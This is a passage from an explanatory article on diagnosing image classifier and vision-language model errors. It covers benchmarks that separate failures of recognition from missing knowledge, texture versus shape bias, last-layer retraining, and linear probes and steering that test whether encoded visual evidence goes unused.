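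One remedy is to use pictures that contradict expectations. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) required its question writers to ask neutrally about the unusual part of a picture and to offer wrong answers that common sense would suggest. For a blue banana, the wrong answers might include yellow, green and brown. A model that answers from what bananas usually look like gets the question wrong.

### Failing to see or failing to know

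Once a question is known to require the picture, further questions can narrow down where the model failed. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (July 2026), Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues arrange such tests as a decision tree. Their questions require both recognition and knowledge, such as "Where is the insect in this photograph native to?" They removed every question that any of their four models could answer from a blank white picture.

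The tree has five outcomes:

1. **Unknown entity:** The model doesn't recognise the insect. To count as recognising it, the model must answer "yes" when asked whether it is the correct species and "no" for three others. The extra questions catch models that say "yes" to everything.
2. **Visual-evidence failure:** The model recognises the insect in the original photograph but not in a degraded copy. The researchers add blur, noise and compression in steps until recognition fails.
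3. **Success:** The model recognises the insect and answers the original question correctly.
4. **Unrecallable fact:** The model recognises the insect and answers wrongly, but answers correctly when the question names the species.
5. **Unknown fact:** The model recognises the insect but answers wrongly even when the question names it.

The table shows the range across the four models, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters. The percentages are shares of all questions, including those the models answered correctly. They leave out visual-evidence failures, because the researchers created those on purpose.

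| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Unrecallable fact | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Success | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

In most cases, the most common problem was a missing fact rather than a failure to recognise what the picture showed. But the recognition test is lenient, because the three alternatives are random members of the same broad group, such as other mammals. A model that can tell a bat from a horse may pass without being able to identify the kind of bat. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognise something too coarsely to answer the factual question. Some of the errors counted as missing facts are therefore probably failures of recognition.

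The unrecallable facts are especially interesting for diagnosis because the model passes the recognition test and can state the fact, yet fails to recall it when shown the picture. Someone who asked only the original question would mistake this failure for ignorance.

Vo and colleagues also used the predicted outcome to choose a remedy, and GPT-5 then repaired the picture, identified the entity, put the entity's name into the question or supplied facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Supplying facts contributed the largest share of the gain in most settings, but it would probably help whether or not the diagnosis was right. Putting the name into the question corrected some answers without adding outside facts, which is better evidence that the diagnosis was useful.

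They describe their outcomes as practical labels rather than proven causes. For example, a model might fail the original question because of its wording and succeed on the version with the name because that version is easier to read.

### Simple questions and steady answers

When questions require little knowledge, perception is the main problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. Some use only text, and others include pictures. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and in another it must count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them.

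The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked each one repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average was 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family's questions at least once and solving them consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

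Independent errors would account for part of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. But consistency still matters for diagnosis. If a model answers on one try that the cow has hooves and on the next that it has flippers, neither answer reliably describes what the model detected.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. This percentage depends on the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the exam contains more of what models find hard than everyday use does.

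*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar pattern for intuitive questions about scenes, such as whether an object would fit somewhere. The researchers attributed 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models to visual perception, 41% to inferring things that the picture doesn't show directly, and 5% to abstract reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of each task's failures had the same cause. This suggests that current models share many of these weaknesses and that switching models would not remove them.

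### When an answer is evidence about the model

An answer is good evidence that a model registered something in a picture if it survives rewording, changes when the relevant part of the picture changes, and fails when the picture is missing. Each check can mislead on its own. Here is how two invented models might answer questions about a photograph of a cow on grass:

| What the model receives | Model that uses the picture | Model that gives the usual answer |
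|---|---|---|
| The photograph and "What is the cow standing on?" | Grass | Grass |
| The photograph and "What is under the cow's feet?" | Grass | Grass |
| An edited photograph with sand instead of grass | Sand | Grass |
| The question without a photograph | Grass | Grass |

Rewording a question doesn't separate the two models, because answers based on habit can be as stable as answers based on the image. Mudrakarta and colleagues' system would have passed a test of harmless rewording on many questions because it ignored most of the words. Rewording is still useful, since an answer that changes when "in not many words" is added is unreliable. One should also ask a question that ought to have a different answer, such as what is behind the cow.

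Withholding the picture doesn't separate the models here either, because "grass" is the most likely guess. If a model gives the same answer without the picture, its original answer is weak evidence that it used the picture, though it may have. The check is more informative when the answer is unusual. If a model answers "sand" for the beach cow but "grass" without the picture, "sand" probably came from the photograph.

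Changing the picture is usually the strongest check if the edit changes only the relevant part. Rahimiakbar and colleagues' model changed its answer when marks appeared in the picture, so it was certainly using the picture, but not the polygon's colour. For the cow, one would replace the ground without changing the animal, then compare the result with a control edit that swaps one patch of grass for another. Repeating each question several times shows how much the answers vary without any edit. If a separate model answers the questions, these checks test that model rather than the classifier that failed.

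Even an answer that passes all three checks may not explain the error. Suppose a model labels the beach cow "seal" and reliably answers that the image contains sand. It has detected the sand, but the animal's dark shape may have determined the label. Even if the model's answer gives the sand as the reason for "seal", testing that explanation still requires replacing the sand and running the classification again.

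## Is the missing information absent from the classifier, or present and unused?

A classifier that labels the beach cow "seal" may have encoded nothing useful about the cow, or it may have encoded the cow's shape and given it too little weight in later layers. A saliency map doesn't separate the two cases well, because a "cow" map that is dark on the animal is consistent with both. When VGG-16 labeled a photograph of a cat and a dog "airliner", its "boxer" map still marked the dog, which hints that the network had encoded the dog but doesn't prove it. Questions have a similar limit. The five-outcome tree of Vo and colleagues sorts errors by the answers a model gives, but the model's activations may contain information that never appears in its answers.

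An internal probe tests the activations directly, so it can indicate whether retraining the last layer might fix the error or whether the earlier layers have to change too, which usually takes more data and computation.

The pixels contain everything a person can see in the photograph, so a powerful enough probe could find the cow in them before the network has computed anything. Calling a fact "encoded" is therefore informative only if a simple probe can recover it from a late layer, close to the class scores.

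### Confident answers from a few pixels

Some classifiers need very little of a picture to reach their answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for the smallest sets of pixels that preserve a classifier's answer. Their method starts with the whole picture and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least, replacing it with the average colour. A set of pixels S is sufficient if

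P(c) with only the pixels in S visible ≥ τ,

where τ is a chosen threshold such as 0.99.

For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, they kept the 5% of pixels that this procedure removed last, or about 51 of 1,024. These are the results for ResNet20, a convolutional network:

| Who classified | What they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | Whole pictures | 92.5% |
| ResNet20 | The selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
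| ResNet20 | A random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| New ResNet20, trained on the selected pixels | The selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| New ResNet20, trained on random pixels | A random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |
| Four people | The selected 5% of pixels | 19.2% |

People classified about 94% of the whole pictures correctly, so the selected pixels meant little to them. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

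They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns, because a new network could learn from them. But the first network chose the pixels in every test picture to preserve its own answer, so the positions of those pixels may give that answer away. Random pixels don't have this problem, and the network trained on them still got half the pictures right, five times as many as by guessing, which is safer evidence that a few dozen pixels reveal a lot about the class.

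Different networks also relied on different pixels. One ResNet18 network classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained in the same way from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them.

For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster version of their search method that removes pixels in batches according to their gradients. Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the pixels on average to be 90% confident. In a picture of a pizza, these pixels traced the plate and the table, and in one of a giant panda they included bamboo. Many lay near the borders of the pictures, but part of that pattern may come from the faster search, because on CIFAR-10 it also found pixels near the edges while the original version produced a different pattern.

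Misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones at every threshold. The networks were less confident about the misclassified pictures, which by itself should have made the sets larger. An error may therefore depend on an especially small part of the picture.

But finding that some pixels are sufficient doesn't show that the network didn't use the rest, since other pixels might be sufficient too. The method also doesn't test whether the network encoded evidence that it didn't use, such as the shape of the beach cow.

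### Texture and shape

The best-known claim about what classifiers neglect is that they neglect shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. A standard ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. People mostly classified the pictures by shape. The same kind of network learned to use shape when trained on pictures repainted in other styles, so its design did not prevent this.

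Researchers usually summarise such tests with one number:

shape bias = answers that match the shape / answers that match either the shape or the texture.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that an ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of such pictures and the texture in 48.4%. Its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. This measure leaves out the remaining 40% of pictures, which the network gave some other label.

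Hermann and colleagues traced most of the bias toward texture to the training data. Standard training crops each picture at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, which often cuts off the object's outline. With larger crops, longer training, and added blur, noise and colour changes, the shape bias rose to 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also found that a probe could extract more shape information from the later layers than the network's answers reflected, so an answer based on texture doesn't show that the network failed to encode the shape.

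Shape bias is a flawed measure because it is a ratio. Suppose one network names the shape in 5% of the pictures and the texture in 5%, and another names each in 45%. Both have a shape bias of 50%, although the second uses both cues far better. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measured the use of each cue separately and found differences of this kind. Training on a mix of altered pictures led networks to use both shape and texture, while adversarial training did not increase the use of either.

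*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original claim. They point out that the repainted pictures show the texture across the background as well as the object, which gives texture an unfair advantage. People chose their answers from silhouette icons, which may have made them think of shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. An older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76%, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%.

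These figures suggest that the older network relied heavily on the shapes of small parts, but the tests removed unequal amounts of texture and shape. By Burgert and colleagues' measurements, smoothing removed about half of the texture, while shuffling removed more than four fifths of the shape. Stronger smoothing might have hurt the network more. Tests that set shape against texture still show a preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) found this preference in standard vision encoders on a small version of ImageNet, and found that language guidance during training shifted them towards shape.

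### Retraining the last layer

If a network encodes the right feature but gives it too little weight, changing only the feature weights should correct its errors. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this with deep feature reweighting, the correction method that Delzer and Bender describe.

Their main example was Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. Only 240 of the 4,795 pictures show a mismatch, such as a duck in a forest. Kirichenko and colleagues reported the accuracy for whichever combination of bird and background the network handled worst. They also tested the networks on birds against plain grey:

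| Training pictures with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any mismatched pictures, and it misclassified most of the worst group. Yet it recognised the birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had evidently encoded the information needed to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

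To correct this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. On the standard dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the usual backgrounds no longer helped the network as much. On a hair-colour task, where only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

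The new last layer works like a linear probe, since it learns to extract information from frozen activations. Unlike most probes, it then becomes part of the classifier, so an improvement shows that the classifier can use that information.

These networks had a head start because they had already been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognise, which determined the label. When the top digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks relied on it completely and had 0% accuracy on pictures where the two halves disagreed. But when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, a linear probe could still recover its class with high accuracy.

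Retraining the last layer helped much less with shape. It raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on repainted pictures raised it to 81.4%. Some of the shape information may have been missing from the last layer's inputs, or present in a form that a single linear layer couldn't extract.

### When a model lacks the name

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) found a different kind of failure in vision-language models. When asked what object a photograph showed, LLaVA1.5-7B named the correct ImageNet class for only 22.8% of the pictures. CLIP-L, LLaVA's image encoder, got 74.8% right when it chose from the list of class names. Choosing from a list is easier, but LLaVA's best result was still 47.6% when Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to all 1,000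 names.

They then trained a linear probe on LLaVA's last-layer activations, and it reached 77.1%. A similar probe on CLIP-L reached 85.2%, so a little information may have been lost in the language model, but far more remained than you would guess from LLaVA's answers.

LLaVA's errors often came from a missing link between the image and the class name. LLaVA correctly classified 82.7% of the pictures from classes that its training data mentioned more than 10,000 times, but only 3.0% of those from classes with fewer than 10 mentions. CLIP-L's accuracy did not follow this pattern, so the rare classes were not simply harder to see. Training only the small component that connects the image encoder to the language model raised LLaVA's accuracy to 85.7%.

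This case also shows how a probe can lead us to overestimate what a model has learned. The probe learned from ImageNet's labelled training pictures which activation patterns go with which names. LLaVA may have encoded everything that distinguishes a rare bird without having learned its name. In that case, the probe's success shows that the visual evidence was present in LLaVA's activations, but the name came from the probe's own training.

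### Estimating how often evidence goes unused

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, October 2026) tried to measure how many errors are visual-representation failures, in which the model has not encoded the evidence for the correct answer, and how many are visual-utilization failures, in which it has encoded the evidence but not used it successfully.

LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about objects in 6,074 photographs, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" They had to choose from 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes. These questions suit the purpose because the evidence lies in a known part of the picture, inside a box that annotators had drawn around the object.

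Their probe, VELens, uses the model's own vocabulary. A language model's output head turns its final activations into a score for every word. VELens applies this head much earlier, to the image tokens inside the box at every layer, and ranks the words by their scores. For each token it computes

evidence = rival words ranked below the correct word / all rival words.

For example, if the traffic light is red and "red" outranks 8 of the 10 other colours, the evidence is 0.8. Averaging over the object's tokens gives one number per layer. A logistic regression, trained on objects with known attributes, combines these numbers into a yes or no. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. The evidence counts as present only if both probes give a positive result.

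In these models, the image tokens come before the question and can't take in information from it, so the attribute evidence comes from the picture, not the wording. On test pictures, the best combination of probes had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

The probes found the evidence for 84.4% of the questions LLaVA got wrong and 70.0% of those Qwen got wrong. If the probes were perfect, these would be the shares of errors in which the model had the evidence but did not use it.

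### Allowing for an imperfect probe

The probes are not perfect, so Veikherman and colleagues calculated bounds. They ran the probes again on two altered versions of each picture. One obscured the object with noise, and the other highlighted it by blurring everything else. Neither change altered the correct answer.

Let *a* be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original picture. Let *b* be that share after the object is obscured, and *h* the share after it is highlighted. Then

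1 − a/b ≤ share of errors with unused evidence ≤ (1 − a) / (1 − h).

In an example with invented numbers, the probe finds no evidence in 20% of the errors, in 80% after the evidence is obscured, and in 5% after it is highlighted. The share of errors in which the classifier has the evidence is then at least 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%, and at most 0.80/0.95, or about 84%. The probe's uncorrected results would give 80%.

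Let *m* be the share of errors in which the evidence is missing. If the probe correctly finds nothing in at least 80% of those cases, these correct results make up at least 0.80 × *m* of all errors. The probe found nothing in only 20% of all errors, so *m* is at most 0.20/0.80, or 25%. This gives the lower bound: the evidence is present in at least 75% of errors. The upper bound follows in the same way from the cases in which the evidence is present.

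Both arguments assume what Veikherman and colleagues call probe dominance. The probe must find no evidence at least as often when evidence is truly missing as on the obscured pictures, and it must find evidence at least as often when evidence is truly present as on the highlighted pictures.

Under these bounds, LLaVA failed to use encoded evidence in at least 77.5% of its errors, and Qwen in at least 61.0%. The upper bound was less informative because highlighting the object hardly changed how often the probe found evidence.

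The assumption is reasonable but impossible to check directly, since nobody can observe which errors truly lack the evidence. It could fail if the probe infers an attribute from the kind of object. If a model has encoded a banana but not its colour, the probe might still detect evidence for "yellow" because the model's vocabulary associates "banana" with "yellow". The probe would make this mistake less often on the obscured pictures, because noise hides the banana as well as its colour. If the probe found no evidence in only 40% of the cases where it is missing, instead of the 80% in the example, the lower bound would fall from 75% to 1 − 0.20/0.40, or 50%.

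Some of the errors may also come from the labels. Veikherman and colleagues merged many descriptions to get a short list of shapes, and both "octagonal" and "diamond shaped" became "triangular". The official answer for a stop sign is therefore as wrong as a model's answer of "round". The probe was trained on the same merged labels, so it might well find evidence for "triangular", and the error would then be classed as a failure to use that evidence. This problem should be smaller for colours and materials, where the merged descriptions are mostly closer in meaning, and the general pattern was the same for all three attributes.

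### Directing attention to the object

If a model has encoded the evidence but doesn't use it, making the model attend to the object should help. Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from every word of the question to the image tokens inside the box. At each layer, this multiplied the weight of those tokens by about 7.4 before the weights were rescaled to add up to 1.

The change corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. It helped about twice as often where the evidence seemed to be present, which supports the diagnosis. It also made about 5% of the previously correct answers wrong.

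Still, three quarters of the errors with evidence remained. The model may fail to use evidence for reasons other than attention, or the probe may have been wrong about some of these cases. If the evidence had been missing in the 12%, attending to the object could have corrected the answer only by luck. This could happen fairly often with only five shapes to choose from, but the probe probably missed the evidence in some of these cases. Directing the same amount of attention to a different part of the picture would show how many answers become correct by chance.

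### Readable is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that the fact can be decoded from the activations. The model may have no way to decode it, and even if the model does use the fact, it may rely on a different pattern in the activations.

Part of the remedy is to limit what the probe itself can learn. The final regression in VELens receives only one number per layer, so it can learn much less on its own than a probe that receives thousands. One can also train the same probe on activations from a network with random weights. If it does nearly as well there, its success on the trained network is weak evidence of what that network has learned.

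Such controls still test only whether a fact is readable. To find out whether the model uses a pattern, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), de Senneville, Bou and colleagues did this in November with Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters.

They compared an ordinary trained probe with one that they derived from the model itself. Their method asks the model a question, such as which word best describes the object's colour, and computes how its answer would respond to small changes in the image tokens. This uses the same kind of gradient as a saliency map, but with respect to image tokens instead of pixels. Averaged over a few pictures, it gives a linear approximation,

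score of a word ≈ w · J(v − v₀),

where v is the average of the object's image tokens, v₀ is the average over the example pictures, J holds the gradients and w is the word's vector in the output head. The direction that should turn "yellow" into "pink" is then Jᵀ(w(pink) − w(yellow)).

To test each probe, they added its direction to the object's image tokens and asked the model about the object again, in different words from those they had used to derive the direction. Steering succeeded if the model gave the new answer. All of these results use 16 example pictures per concept:

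| Fact | Reading: trained probe | Reading: derived probe | Steering: trained probe | Steering: derived probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.0% | 72.5% | 26.0% | 83.5% |
| Material | 63.6% | 78.9% | 22.5% | 82.2% |
| Object name | 86.8% | 78.7% | 9.7% | 43.8% |

The trained probe (last row) was the best at reading object names, and was even more accurate than the model's own answers (82.3%). But changing the pattern it had found seldom changed the model's answer, and this steering success fell further, to 5.0%, with 256 pictures per concept. The probe had found a pattern that accompanies the object's name, but the model's answers depended mostly on something else.

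The comparison somewhat favours the derived probe, because its direction is designed to maximise the effect of an edit of a given size. A larger edit along the trained probe's direction might have worked more often, but larger edits also cause more unintended changes. When de Senneville and colleagues adjusted the edits on a wider set of attributes so that each method succeeded 40% of the time, the trained probe's edits changed the name of the object in 16.8% of cases and the derived probe's in 4.7%.

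The derived probe only approximates the model. On open questions about colour, material, shape and activity, its answer exactly matched the model's about a third of the time. Successful steering shows that a pattern can change the answer, but not that the pattern caused a particular error.

A causal check on the beach cow would strengthen the "cow" pattern in the classifier's activations for the misclassified photograph and see whether the label changes from "seal" to "cow". Strengthening an unrelated pattern by the same amount would serve as a control. If only the first edit corrects the label, the later layers can use evidence for a cow when there is more of it. Weakening the "cow" pattern from its original level would test whether the classifier was already using that evidence. If the "cow" score falls, it was, but the evidence was not enough to make "cow" the top label.

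### From vision-language models to plain classifiers

The estimates of 84.4% and 70.0% come from two models with about 7 billion parameters each and from questions about three kinds of attribute. They shouldn't be applied to a classifier such as ResNet-50. A vision-language model encodes the picture before it receives the question, so its image tokens have to hold information that might answer many questions, and much of it will go unused for any one question. A plain classifier always answers the same question, and its training does little to preserve information that doesn't help predict the label.

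A plain classifier also has fewer steps at which evidence can be lost than a visual question answering model, which has to process a question, find the object it mentions and put the answer into words. The classifier's class scores are usually weighted sums of the last layer's inputs, so retraining that layer can correct many errors.

The distinction between missing and unused evidence also applies to plain classifiers, as do the bounds. An engineer could train a probe for "cow" on a network's late activations, obscure and highlight the animals in the misclassified photographs, and use the same formulas. The results on Waterbirds and on shape suggest that unused evidence is common in plain classifiers too, but they don't measure the share of ordinary errors it contributes to.

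Training can also change what a classifier uses without changing its accuracy. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, trained one vision transformer to write captions for pictures of birds and another to name the species. They then trained both as plain classifiers of the same 200 species. Learning from captions didn't improve accuracy, but that network's saliency maps highlighted the birds' parts more and the background less. The maps can't show whether the other network failed to encode those parts or encoded them and used the background as well.

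### When the information is really missing

A probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the classifier lacks it. The probe may have had too few examples, been applied to the wrong layer, or been too simple. For instance, VELens did worse on shape than on colour or material. It scores each image token separately, but an object's outline extends over many tokens, so VELens may miss shape information that the model has encoded.

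The clearest candidate for a case where the information is absent is an experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained networks on pictures with a digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, a linear probe could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy. When it matched in only 99% of them, the probe recovered the vehicle almost as well as it did from a network trained on the vehicles alone. The network could evidently learn to recognise the vehicles, but did not need to when a much simpler cue was always right. A more flexible probe, or one applied to an earlier layer, might still have recovered some information about the vehicle.

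A stricter test compares two pictures that differ only in the fact in question, such as a cow and a seal of the same size on the same beach. If all information has to pass through a certain layer, and its activations are identical for both pictures, later layers can't distinguish them. Activations are rarely identical in practice, so one would check whether they differ more between the two pictures than they do after a trivial change, such as adding faint noise.

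The information may also be missing from the photograph itself, since a cow that covers only a dozen pixels may be unrecognisable to any network. One can test this by training a new network to find cows in the same shrunken photographs. If it also fails, the photographs probably contain too little information. If it succeeds, but varied probes fail on all the late layers of the old network and retraining the old network's last layer doesn't help, then the old network probably never encoded the cow in a usable form.
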